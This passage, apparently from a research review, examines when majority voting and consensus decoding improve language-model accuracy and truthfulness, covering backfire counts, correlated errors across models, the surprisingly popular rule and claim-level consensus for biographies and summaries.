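| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | about 70 points |

Majority voting can lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average, if the total gain on the remaining questions is larger than the total loss. Suppose the model is right 20% of the time on six of ten questions and 55% of the time on the other four, and that voting lowers accuracy to zero on the six and raises it to 100% on the four. Six questions lose 20 points each and four gain 45 each, so average accuracy rises from 34% to 40%.

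With many samples, voting can lower accuracy on a question by at most 50 percentage points. The right answer loses only if some wrong answer is at least as common, so the right answer's share is at most one half when it loses. With four options, the right answer can win with a share just above one quarter, so voting can raise accuracy on a question by almost 75 points.

A high backfire count is to be expected on a hard test. A question whose accuracy falls from 2% to zero counts as much as one whose accuracy falls from 45% to zero, so nearly every question that the vote gets wrong is a backfire unless the model never gave the right answer. After voting, Qwen is wrong on 63.1% of the questions and Llama on 68.7%, not far above their backfire rates. The count mostly reflects how difficult the test is for these models. Voting is still worth using, since a user who doesn't know which questions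 it will help or hurt does better on average with it.

Qwen's average gain is less reliable than the table suggests, though. On the 151 questions that Bahuguna held back, its accuracy was 0.318 with either one sample or 64. The whole gain came from the 47 exploratory questions, which were easier. Accuracy on those rose from 0.418 to about 0.53. Llama did improve on the 151 held-back questions, from 0.252 to 0.305.

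For deciding whether to vote, it is more useful to count how many wrong answers voting fixes and how many right answers it breaks. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Self-Consistency Hurts* for two models with a billion parameters or fewer, each in a full and a compressed version, on two math tests. Compared with greedy decoding, a five-sample vote fixed between 4% and 12.5% of the answers and broke between 3% and 10.5%. Voting raised accuracy by 1.5 to 7 points in seven of the eight settings and lowered it by 3 points in the other. In 80–90% of the broken cases, the winning answer had only one or two of the five votes, so the outcome was nearly random. With more samples, the vote would settle on the right answer for some of these questions and on the wrong answer for others.

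### Trying to pick the questions to vote on

A system that could detect which questions voting hurts could use a single sample on those and vote on the rest. Bahuguna calculated that using the correct answers to choose the best number of samples for each question would bring Qwen to 0.486 and Llama to 0.440. Some of that gain is luck, because the calculation used the same samples to choose the number and to score it. A more realistic figure is 10 to 12 points above a single sample for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. Bahuguna then looked at three signals that are available without the correct answers.

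The agreement rule draws eight samples and returns their most common answer if it has at least 75% of the votes. Otherwise it takes a full vote over 64 samples. This scored 0.368 for Qwen and 0.312 for Llama, almost exactly the same as always using 64 votes, with about a third fewer samples. High agreement was a poor sign that an answer was right. When at least three quarters of all the samples agreed, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, and Llama's low-agreement answers did slightly better. Bahuguna leaves the reason open, but the rule's design explains part of the result. The rule only chooses between a small vote and a large one, and if six of eight samples agree, 64 samples will usually give the same answer. It therefore has little chance to avoid the cases where voting hurts.

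*Average uncertainty over the text* is the entropy of the next-token probabilities (how spread out they are), averaged over the whole response. When this signal is low, the system accepts the result of a small vote. Accuracy again matched that of fixed voting. The responses were about 600 tokens long, and only one token was the answer. Leaving out that token changed the average from 0.2232 to 0.2237, so the signal measures how predictable the model's prose is.

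Bahuguna then drew another 12,672 samples from Qwen and compared the probability of the chosen letter with that of the next most likely letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter was typically more than 700 million times as likely. The reasoning before the letter apparently determines the answer, so the uncertainty lies in which chain of reasoning the model happens to write.

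This last signal carries some information across different questions. Over the whole test, 82.0% of right samples and 76.2% of wrong ones passed a high-confidence threshold. Among samples for the same question, however, right ones passed it 1.4 points less often (with a 95% interval from 5.0 points less to 2.1 points more). A vote chooses among answers to the same question, so the signal doesn't help it. Bahuguna didn't build a system on the signal, and a cleverer rule might still extract something from it. But in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested 280 combinations of confidence-weighting method, model and dataset and found none that beat plain voting.

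Bahuguna has corrected the study twice since the first version, in August 2026. That version attributed the first two failures to confidence not tracking correctness. The second version withdrew this as a general explanation, because the average over the text did not measure confidence in the answer, and the letter's probability does track correctness across questions. It also withdrew the claim that GPQA Diamond is uniformly hard, because some of its questions were very easy for each model.

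The third version withdrew support for a result about estimating the best number of votes from a few samples. The records behind that result were missing, and when Bahuguna reran the analysis with 20 random seeds, its three verdicts held for only 8, 14 and 14 of the seeds, respectively. The backfire counts have held up. Breaking ties at random instead of alphabetically still leaves Qwen's count between 109 and 113 of the 198 questions.

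### What voting adds for newer models

Bahuguna also tried to test three reasoning models, but one wasn't available on the hosted service and the other two wrote such long chains of reasoning that a comparable test was too expensive. Other researchers have found that voting still helps open reasoning models on contest mathematics. Komiyama and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. A majority vote over five samples scored 85.4%, while other ways of picking one of the five, including random choice, reward models and a language model as judge, scored between 75.8% and 82.9%. They estimated that infinitely many votes would score 90.0%.

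The same study reports 93.3% for a weighted vote that combines GPT-OSS-20B with a model that reaches only 73.0% alone. Mixing models can change which answer is most common, so the combined vote can exceed the limit for either model. But the exam has 30 problems, so the improvement over 90.0% is one problem.

Majority voting also helps outside mathematics. On a test with questions from several fields, *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 70.7% with one sample to 74.6% with 16, though each doubling of the number of samples added less than the one before. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models, majority voting beat more elaborate ways of using extra computation, such as having the model revise its answer repeatedly.

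Majority voting can add little accuracy on tests that a model has nearly mastered. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on MATH-500, where it got 98% with one sample, 99.2% with three and 99.6% with 15. Loo considers this gain too small to justify 15 times the computation. But it also means four fifths fewer errors, which might justify the computation if errors have serious consequences. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained 0.4 points from 20 samples on HotpotQA, a test of questions that draw on several documents, which is one more right answer out of 250. Flash-Lite's accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly beyond 15 samples, but this may be because these tests used a second model to pick the consensus instead of a program to count votes.

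Stronger models have replaced these 2025 Gemini models, so these figures don't show how much a current frontier model would gain from voting. The limit that Bay and Yearick describe, however, applies to any model. Training models to reason also seems to reduce how much voting can help. Althoubi found that switching on a model's reasoning mode made the set of problems that a vote could decide 2.7 times smaller.

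For many of the remaining errors, none of the samples has the right answer, so no method that picks from the samples can fix them. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent contest problems. A vote over 16 samples was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one sample was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, at least one sample was right in only 43% of cases.

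Ma and Zhang then tried to correct the vote with eight further attempts, replacing it only if enough of them agreed on a different answer. More reasoning by the same model usually confirmed the original vote. Running programs written by the model worked better. When at least six of the eight programs had to agree, they corrected 2.6 votes per hundred and made no correct vote wrong. A stronger model also corrected many of a weaker model's votes, but the combination did no better than a majority vote over eight samples from the stronger model alone.

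## Does polling one or several models make short factual answers more truthful?

Voting can correct a calculation mistake because different chains of reasoning can reach the same right answer, while mistakes often lead to different wrong answers. Recalling a fact usually doesn't involve several lines of reasoning. Every sample relies on the same association the model learned in training, so if that association is wrong, most samples will repeat the error.

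In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" a probability of 0.01, so a majority vote would return BMW almost every time.

The study tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions with one short answer each, such as who wrote a certain book. For each question, it drew 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1.

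| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Best-scoring sample, according to a classifier | 23.7% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

Voting removes some recall errors, since it gained 8.7 points over a single random sample. But greedy decoding got almost all of that gain from one run. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong.

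The classifier in the table uses the model's internal activations to estimate whether an answer is correct. Gekhman and colleagues also had it score the right answer when the model had never produced that answer. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored this missing answer above every wrong one. The network apparently held the relevant information in these cases, but no vote over its outputs could have selected the right answer.

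### Misconceptions that models learn from people

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a set of questions designed to bring out *imitative falsehoods*, false answers that a model gives because people often write them. One question is which fruit Adam and Eve ate according to the Bible. The Bible doesn't name the fruit, but many people would say it was an apple.

Larger models of the time did worse on these questions than smaller ones, possibly because a model that predicts human text more accurately also reproduces common misconceptions more accurately. *TruthfulQA* concluded that simply making models larger was unlikely to solve the problem.

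The test is deliberately hard. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) explains that 437 of the 817 questions were included because a model got them wrong. The test's designers wrote the other 380 expecting models to fail. The scores therefore can't show how often models repeat misconceptions in ordinary use. But they do point to a kind of error that voting is the wrong way to fix, because a model that has learned a popular misconception will tend to give it as its most common answer.

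### Twenty-five samples from each of five models

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether voting makes answers more truthful. They used five open models: Gemma-3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. All the questions had yes/no or true/false answers, and they came from four sources:

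- 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions
- 100 factual questions from BoolQ
- 100 questions from Com2Sense, which asks whether a described scenario makes sense
- 100 forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended

They drew 25 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 and another 25 at 1.0. The table uses the samples drawn at 1.0 and compares the average accuracy (%) of one sample with that of a majority vote over all 25.

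| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | BoolQ | Com2Sense | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.3 → 28.7 | 61.1 → 61.0 | not reported | 52.6 → 53.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.1 → 11.7 | 74.0 → 79.9 | 62.5 → 38.9 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 11.7 → 8.7 | 80.1 → 80.0 | 65.0 → 41.2 | 49.3 → 45.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.2 → 25.1 | 74.8 → 77.0 | 51.7 → 28.3 | 49.8 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4 → 20.2 | 69.9 → 69.9 | 75.6 → 77.1 | 51.8 → 52.1 |

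Voting raised accuracy in 8 of the 19 cases, lowered it in 10 and left it unchanged in one. Because the tests are small, the margin of error on a vote's accuracy is usually 8 to 10 points either way on the three tests with 100 questions, and up to about 15 points on the 35 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The study can rule out large, consistent gains but not gains of two or three points.

Four other rules did no better overall. One returned the answer with the highest confidence, and another weighted each vote by its stated confidence. A third weighted votes by how popular the model predicted the answer would be, which raised Gemma's accuracy on BoolQ from 61.1% to 69.9% but lowered GPT-OSS-20B's from 74.0% to 66.9%. The fourth was the "surprisingly popular" rule, which picks the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted.

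On the forecasting questions, single samples were right about half the time, no better than random guessing, and none of the rules did reliably better. If a model has no useful information about an event, voting can't make its answers more accurate.

The Com2Sense result is harder to believe. GPT-OSS-20B scored 62.5% with one sample and 38.9% with a vote. Even if every sample was right on the questions the vote got right, an average of about 39% of the samples would have to be right on the others. Votes that close should often change from one batch of samples to the next, but the most common answer on Com2Sense changed in only 1.5% of cases between the two temperatures. The drops for the three affected models are also nearly identical, between 23.4 and 23.8 points. A fault in how the study processed the responses seems more likely than a real effect of voting. For example, the study left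 unclear responses out of the vote and counted ties as "false".

### How far the negative result extends

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues report 5.7% accuracy (2 out of 35) on the questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They take this as a sign that the models are systematically drawn to wrong answers. But the exam's makers tested candidate questions on leading models and kept many because the models got them wrong. On a yes/no question, models that fail all give the same wrong answer, so this screening favored questions on which models share an error. It would also have favored questions whose official answer is mistaken.

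The low score still suggests that errors carry over from one model to another. If the five models' errors were unrelated to those of the models used for screening, the five should have got about half of these questions right, but they did far worse. The score doesn't show how often errors carry over on questions that weren't selected for it.

The yes/no format also matters, because it puts all wrong answers on the same option. In this important respect it is the least favorable setting for voting, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call it the most favorable. Suppose a model is asked who wrote a novel and names the right author in 30% of samples and seven other people in 10% each. Voting returns the right author. If the model is instead asked whether that author wrote the novel, the other 70% of samples might all become "no", and voting would return the wrong answer.

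*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 ten-option questions that every model got wrong. On these, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer ranged from about 23%, roughly what random choice would produce, to 100%. Only seven questions led at least 36 of the 37 models to the same wrong answer. So even when every model is wrong, their answers often differ to some extent.

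Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute voting's success in mathematics to verifiers, such as programs that check an answer, which filter out wrong answers. This can't explain the gains from self-consistency, because majority voting uses no verifier, and researchers use the answer key only afterwards, to grade the result.

Their own measurements suggest a better explanation: voting works on MATH, a set of competition problems, because the right answer usually gets the most votes. They drew 200 samples for each of 128 problems, and the most common answer was wrong on only 3.9–25.8% of the problems, depending on the model. On those problems, 65–87% of the wrong responses gave the same answer. The share was lower, at 20–63%, on a harder contest, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

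They also infer that repeated samples lack diversity because the most common answer changed across temperatures in only 2.9% of cases overall. But a vote over 25 samples can be stable even when many individual samples disagree. If 70% of a model's samples gave one answer at both temperatures, the winner would differ between two such votes only about 3% of the time.

These objections narrow the conclusion, but it remains true that when every sample gives the same answer, counting votes can't show whether that answer is right. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the version of the study for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, states the main finding more cautiously, concluding in its summary that polling "usually" doesn't make answers more truthful when there is no easy way to check them.

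### Voting across different models

Models with different training might make different mistakes and could then correct each other. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested this by pooling the samples from all five models, 125 per question. No rule consistently beat the pooled majority vote, and pooling didn't restore a reliable gain over single samples. If each model mostly agrees with itself, 125 votes provide little more information than five. The pool also gave a model with 4 billion parameters as much weight as one with 235 billion.

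Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared mistakes on a much larger scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using models' answers from two public leaderboards.

| | HELM leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when two models are both wrong | 60% | 42.3% |
| Same, if models picked wrong answers at random | 33.3% | 12.7% |

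Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, were similar in size, or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after accounting for these similarities. Choosing the best model from each of several companies therefore provides less variety than it might seem to.

These percentages cover only cases where both models are wrong. The benefit of voting also depends on how often the models fail on the same questions. Suppose three models each get 60% of a set of four-option questions right, and ties break at random. If the models err independently and choose wrong options at random, their vote is right about 71% of the time. If two wrong models choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, as on HELM, this falls only to about 69%. But if all three models fail on the same questions, the vote is right 60% of the time, no better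 than one model.

Models can also agree without sharing any relevant facts or misconceptions. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models 10,000 random 32-character strings and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, yet some pairs of models agreed more often than their general preferences for certain letters would predict, with correlations as high as 0.35. Similar training or design may lead models to react to the same characters in similar ways. The experiment doesn't show how much of the agreement on real questions arises this way.

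Some evidence suggests that newer commercial models also share errors. In an exploratory check on graduate-level science questions, Ding found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong options more often than chance would predict.

Combining models can still help. In *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025) tested teams drawn from 15 open models with 6 to 141 billion parameters. They used 11 sets of questions, including *TruthfulQA*, eight subject tests in fields such as virology and world religions, and two reasoning tests. Each team split a budget of about 40 samples equally among its members, and they compared it with a single model that used the whole budget.

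Among 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models, 92% were more accurate than their best member voting alone. The average improvement was 1.3% over the best member and 3.7% over the median member. The median may be the fairer comparison for a user who doesn't know in advance which model is best. However, all the teams came from the same 15 models, so they overlap heavily and their results aren't independent. The accuracy figures are also averages over all 11 tests, so the gain on factual questions alone could be larger or smaller.

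Till and colleagues found that teams of stronger models gained more reliably, which seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that stronger models share more errors. Till and colleagues suggest that a strong model also repeats its own wrong answers more consistently, so it has more to gain from other models' answers. Both findings could be true, because Kim and colleagues compared models with each other, while Till and colleagues compared a team with repeated samples from one of its members.

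One drawback is that a team can outvote the only member that knows the answer. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, address this by giving more accurate models more weight. If the models' errors are independent, the best weight for a model with accuracy x on questions with K options is

log[(K − 1) · x / (1 − x)].

With four options, a model that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 3.3, and one that is right 60% of the time gets 1.5. The stronger model can outvote two of the weaker ones but not three. If all the models are equally accurate, their weights are equal and the rule becomes plain majority voting.

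Setting these weights normally requires questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues instead estimate each model's accuracy from how often its answers match those of the others, and report that votes weighted this way beat majority voting on a broad test of knowledge. The method can overestimate accuracy when errors are correlated, because models that share many mistakes also match each other often.

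Averaging works better for numerical estimates, where errors can fall on opposite sides of the truth. In *Wisdom of the Machines* (AAMAS 2026), Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues asked three vision models to estimate the weights of people and small objects and the prices of products from photographs. For one person, two models guessed too low and the third too high, and the median was closer to the truth than any single model's estimate. Overall, the median of the three models' estimates beat 68% of individual guesses. Sampling one model repeatedly at higher temperatures brought no significant benefit. This supports using different models instead of more samples, but the task was visual estimation, and yes/no answers have no middle value at which opposite errors could cancel.

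### Looking for the surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed the surprisingly popular rule in 2017 to find the correct answer when the majority of a human crowd is wrong. Each person answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer.

Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 80% of people wrongly say yes. They expect 95% of the crowd to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg but also that many people will guess Philadelphia, so they predict that 80% will say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. The actual share is 80%, so "no" is more popular than people predicted and the rule picks it.

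The rule depends on an informed minority that anticipates the majority's mistake. Repeated samples from one model contain no such minority, because they all come from the same network. In their tests, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also collected the predictions with a separate prompt. For a single model, the rule therefore mostly measures whether the model over- or underestimates how often it gives a certain answer, which has no clear connection to the truth.

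The results fit this. On Humanity's Last Exam, the rule scored 8.4% to 28.7% across the five models, and majority voting scored 8.7% to 28.7%. On BoolQ, the rule stayed within about two points of majority voting. According to an appendix to the study, the rule produces large gains on Humanity's Last Exam, but these single-model results do not show them.

The main text instead reports that reversing the rule gave 80% accuracy on that exam, and infers that the rule's signal pointed away from the truth. But on yes/no questions that models nearly always get wrong, reversing almost any rule will look successful. Reversing GPT-OSS-120B's majority vote, for example, would have scored about 91%.

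Ai and colleagues studied a version of the rule that estimates the predictions from how different models' answers correlate. They proved that, if the models' errors are independent, majority voting separates the right answer from the wrong ones at least as well as the rule does on average. They explain this by saying that language models have weaker systematic biases than human crowds, which leaves the rule less to correct. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the shared errors that Kim and colleagues found, but under both accounts the rule is not a reliable fix.

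A related idea did help older models on *TruthfulQA*. Like Holtzman and colleagues, Goel divided each listed answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic lead-in, and chose the answer with the highest ratio. This favors answers that the question makes much more likely over answers that are common in general. For example, The Hague is a less common answer than Amsterdam to questions about Dutch cities, but it is the correct answer to a question about the seat of government.

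For LLaMA-2 7B, a base model from 2023, accuracy rose from 34% to 58%. The ratio corrected 313 wrong answers and made 120 right answers wrong. Accuracy fell from 86% to 29% on questions about logical truisms, and from 75% to 8% in the "misinformation" category, where the right answer is often "I have no comment". The method discounts common answers whether or not they are true, so it suits a test full of popular misconceptions better than ordinary questions.

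### Where voting has raised accuracy

The clearest successes come from systems whose samples can draw on different evidence. *Aviary* (2024) tested agents, language models that can take several steps and use tools, on multiple-choice biology questions about either the research literature or DNA sequences. Majority voting raised the agents' accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both kinds of question. A language model without tools gained only about 10 points, even though it started from a much lower accuracy.

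One likely reason is that each run of an agent can search differently and find different evidence, so an agent's mistakes vary more than those of a model answering from memory. Part of the gain may also come from filtering, because the researchers removed runs that failed or ended in "unsure" before counting the votes.

Voting can also help when the prompt contains the facts. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) reports better accuracy on questions about clinical data supplied with each question. A model can misread a table in one sample and read it correctly in the next. This is evidence that voting makes answers more faithful to a source, but it doesn't show that voting corrects errors in what a model has learned.

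Whether voting makes answers more truthful depends mainly on where the errors come from. Voting helps with errors that vary from one sample to the next, such as a misreading or an unlucky search, but not with a false association that the samples or models share. Using different models can add variety if they are about equally good. Tools don't entirely remove the problem of shared errors, because runs that all retrieve the same mistaken page can agree on its mistake.

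## Can consensus reduce false statements in long answers and summaries?

Two long answers to the same question almost never match, so a program can't count votes for them as it does for short answers. It can return the answer that best agrees with the others, but that answer may still contain false sentences. In *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025) asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B five times for a biography of Roman Pavlyuchenko, a retired Russian footballer, and got five different dates of birth, all wrong. Any method that returns one of these biographies whole will return a wrong date.

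A method that looks at each claim separately could leave out the date, since no two biographies agree on it. But agreement on single claims can also mislead. Three of the five biographies correctly date his move to the English club Tottenham Hotspur to 2008, while four say he started in Spartak Moscow's youth academy, which is false. Keeping only claims shared by at least four biographies would therefore remove the correct year but not the error about the academy.

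### What a threshold keeps and drops

Suppose a model knows ten central facts about a person, each of which appears in 80% of its samples, and twenty minor facts, each of which appears in 20%. It also invents details. There are forty possible false claims, and each appears in 10% of samples. An average sample then contains 12 true claims and 4 false ones. If claims appear independently of each other, five samples give these expected results:

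| Claims kept | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All those in one sample | 12.0 | 4.0 | 75% |
| In at least 1 of 5 samples | 23.4 | 16.4 | 59% |
| In at least 2 of 5 | 15.2 | 3.3 | 82% |
| In at least 3 of 5 | 10.6 | 0.3 | 97% |
| In all 5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | nearly 100% |

Keeping only claims that appear in at least three samples removes almost all the invented details, but also about 19 of the 20 minor facts. The model rarely mentions those facts, and the method can't distinguish them from equally rare inventions. Requiring two samples gives fewer invented details than a single sample, and more minor facts because the result collects them from several samples. A false claim that the model repeats in 80% of its samples is as likely to survive as a central fact, whatever the threshold.

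### Choosing a whole response or one sentence at a time

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding can choose a whole response by its average similarity to the other sampled responses. Ghosh and colleagues tested this on biographies of 100 people, sampling five per person from each of three models. They graded the biographies with FActScore, which uses a language model to split a text into single facts and check each one against Wikipedia. Compared with an average sample, MBR decoding raised the share of supported facts from 68.1% to 69.6% for Qwen2.5-72B, from 64.1% to 67.6% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 74.0% to 75.6% for OLMo-2-32B. The gain is small because each sample has its own mixture of true and false claims, and MBR decoding picks one sample without changing it.

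Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, choose one sentence at a time. Their method, Sample & Select, has four steps:

1. The model writes five versions of the next sentence.
2. For each word in a version, a program counts how many of the five versions contain that word, then averages these counts over the version.
3. The version with the highest average joins the answer. Versions without a subject and a verb score zero.
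4. The model continues from the chosen sentence with five new versions of the next one.

Suppose we have three versions: "The fire killed four people", "The fire killed four" and "The fire killed six people on Monday". They score 2.6, 2.75 and 2.0. The highest-scoring sentence has the majority number, but it is also the shortest, because a word like "Monday" that appears in only one version lowers the average. Müller and Sennrich found the same bias toward short outputs in translation with utilities that emphasize precision.

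Malon and Zhu tested the method on news summaries, so they measured whether a summary was faithful to its article, not whether it was true. They used 175 articles from each of two standard datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. On SummaC, an automatic measure of whether the article supports the summary, Llama 2 13B scored 0.447 on CNN/Daily Mail with greedy decoding, 0.474 with beam search and 0.619 with Sample & Select. But on QAFactEval, which compares answers drawn from the summary with answers drawn from the article, beam search did better than Sample & Select in three of four combinations of model and dataset.

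The gain was smaller in human ratings than in SummaC scores. On CNN/Daily Mail, crowd workers found no error in 74.7% of summary sentences from Sample & Select and 69.0% of those from beam search. Unsupported sentences fell from 8.5% to 4.6%. On XSum, the error-free shares were almost equal (74.1% and 73.9%). Unsupported sentences fell from 7.7% to 6.1%, but contradictions rose from 0.8% to 2.5%. Word overlap with human-written summaries barely changed, which suggests the summaries did not lose much content.

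Continuing from the chosen sentence was important. When Malon and Zhu instead let the model finish five separate summaries and then picked sentences from them, 12.1% of the summary sentences on CNN/Daily Mail were unsupported, more than with beam search. This may be because a sentence written to follow one opening doesn't always fit another.

### Combining predictions for the next token

*Integrative Decoding* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) generates one new answer from several responses without comparing their sentences. The model first writes up to 16 ordinary responses. The method then builds one prompt for each response, containing the question, that response and a request to answer the question again. The model processes these prompts in parallel. At each step, the method adds up each possible next token's log-probabilities across the prompts, picks the token with the highest total,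 and appends it to every prompt.

The method adds log-probabilities, which is the same as multiplying probabilities, so one prompt that gives a token a very low probability can block it even when most prompts favor it. Suppose the next token is the month of someone's birth. Two prompts give July a probability of 0.7 and May 0.2, while a third gives July 0.05 and May 0.9. The products are 0.0245 for July and 0.036 for May, so May wins although two of the three prompts rank July higher.

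Cheng and colleagues tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on *TruthfulQA*, on lists of five achievements for each of 128 computer scientists, and on LongFact, which asks for long, detailed descriptions. The baselines included universal self-consistency, in which the model itself picks the most consistent response. These are the results for Llama 3 8B, in percent:

| | Greedy | Universal self-consistency | Integrative Decoding |
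|---|---|---|---|
| *TruthfulQA*, truthful answers | 53.4 | 56.8 | 63.4 |
| Achievements, correct | 26.6 | 27.9 | 42.0 |
| LongFact, share of facts judged true | 90.0 | 89.7 | 92.2 |
| LongFact, true facts relative to a target of 128 | 70.7 | 71.8 | 77.7 |

The other models also improved on all three tests, but by very different amounts. Accuracy on the achievements test rose by only 1.1 points for Llama 2 7B and by 15.2 for Gemma 2 9B. This test gives the best evidence that the method makes answers more truthful, because the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, had Wikipedia text to check against and a longer answer could not raise the score. Accuracy also tended to rise with the number of samples, as expected if consensus caused the gains. However, Llama 3 still got more than half of the achievements wrong.

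The LongFact results are harder to interpret. Only the Integrative Decoding prompt included the instruction to "try to add more details", so the extra facts may come from that instruction. GPT-4 also judged these facts without any reference text, so the score measures agreement with what GPT-4 learned in training.

Some of the gain on *TruthfulQA* may reflect caution. When asked whether someone can be born of a virgin, one model using greedy decoding answered yes, according to religious belief, and the judge marked the answer false. With Integrative Decoding, the answer also began with yes but added that this is not a scientifically proven fact, and the judge marked it true. In another case, two answers on why chameleons change color gave the same three reasons, but the judge marked only the one from Integrative Decoding true. When three students graded 128 answers by hand, Integrative Decoding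 scored 65.6%. The next-best method, which prompts the model to extract the correct information from its samples, scored 64.1%, a difference of two questions.

Integrative Decoding needs the model's full next-token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. With four samples, it took about 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding.

### Building a response from shared segments

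Ghosh and colleagues keep the parts that samples share and discard the rest. Their method builds a "consensus graph" from five responses:

1. An algorithm that biologists use to compare protein sequences lines up the responses word by word.
2. Stretches of text that appear in all five responses become fixed points.
3. Between these points, a second language model groups passages that mean the same thing.
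4. The method keeps every passage whose group contains at least a chosen share of the responses.
5. The second model turns the remaining text into fluent prose, or abstains if the fragments don't make sense.

The last step could introduce new errors, but in a manual check of 25 biographies it dropped one claim and added none.

The published results give the number of facts per answered biography. Multiplying that number by the share of people the method gave an answer for counts each refusal as zero facts, so a method can't look better by skipping difficult people. A fact is "true" here if Wikipedia supports it.

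| Facts per person, true / false | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.3-70B | OLMo-2-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sample | 18.6 / 8.2 | 9.7 / 3.8 | 25.3 / 7.6 |
| MBR decoding | 18.7 / 7.7 | 9.9 / 3.3 | 25.3 / 8.0 |
| Graph, at least 2 of 5 | 19.2 / 5.6 | 10.3 / 1.3 | 24.7 / 4.2 |
| Graph, at least 3 of 5 | 14.8 / 2.5 | 7.9 / 0.8 | 15.5 / 2.3 |

Requiring support from two responses removed between a third and two thirds of the false facts, with little change in the number of true ones. Requiring support from three removed at least two thirds of the false facts, but also 18–39% of the true ones. The invented example above shows the same pattern. A rival method that clusters whole sentences did nearly as well for Qwen, with 18.2 true and 5.9 false facts, so the graph itself may matter less than counting support for each part of an answer.

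The grouping step can keep details that appear in only one response. The second model is instructed to treat two passages as equivalent even if one contains only part of the other's information, and the method then keeps the longest passage in the group. If one response says that a player moved to Tottenham and another adds a transfer fee, the fee can be kept with two votes although only one response mentions it. This may help preserve true details, but it also lets through invented ones.

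The best threshold depends on how well known the person is. For famous people, Ghosh and colleagues found that even a very low threshold added many true facts and hardly any false ones. For obscure people, a high threshold worked better, because the samples about them differ mostly in made-up details.

The method also refuses more often. One test asks for scientific references in support of a false claim, so the model should refuse every request. Qwen answered 76% of these requests in an average sample, but only 19% with the two-response threshold and 11% with the three-response threshold. Invented references differ from sample to sample, so the method keeps little of their text. However, a system that always refused would score perfectly on this test. On the biographies, where an answer exists, the two-response threshold reduced the share of people Llama gave an answer about from 59% to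 46%.

### Summaries with a source to check

Summaries can be checked directly against the source document as an alternative to consensus. *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. For each news article, a model generates 16 candidate summaries and 64 pseudo-references. MBR decoding scores each candidate against the pseudo-references, using a utility trained to predict whether one text follows from another. An automatic checker called FENICE scores the candidate against the article. The final score weights consensus at 75% and the source check at 25%.

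The table shows FIZZ scores on CNN/Daily Mail, averaged over three models trained for summarization. FIZZ is a second automatic source checker, and higher scores are better.

| How the system chose the summary | Candidates from random sampling | Candidates from a varied beam search |
|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 39.4 | 68.4 |
| FENICE alone | 55.8 | 68.9 |
| Consensus alone | 47.3 | 60.6 |
| Both | 52.4 | 65.9 |

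Consensus helped when the candidates came from random sampling, which produces many stray errors, but lowered the score when they came from beam search. Checking candidates against the source, without consensus, did best in both cases. The comparison somewhat favors FENICE because it works similarly to FIZZ. Consensus did better on measures related to its own utility, a metric bias known from translation.

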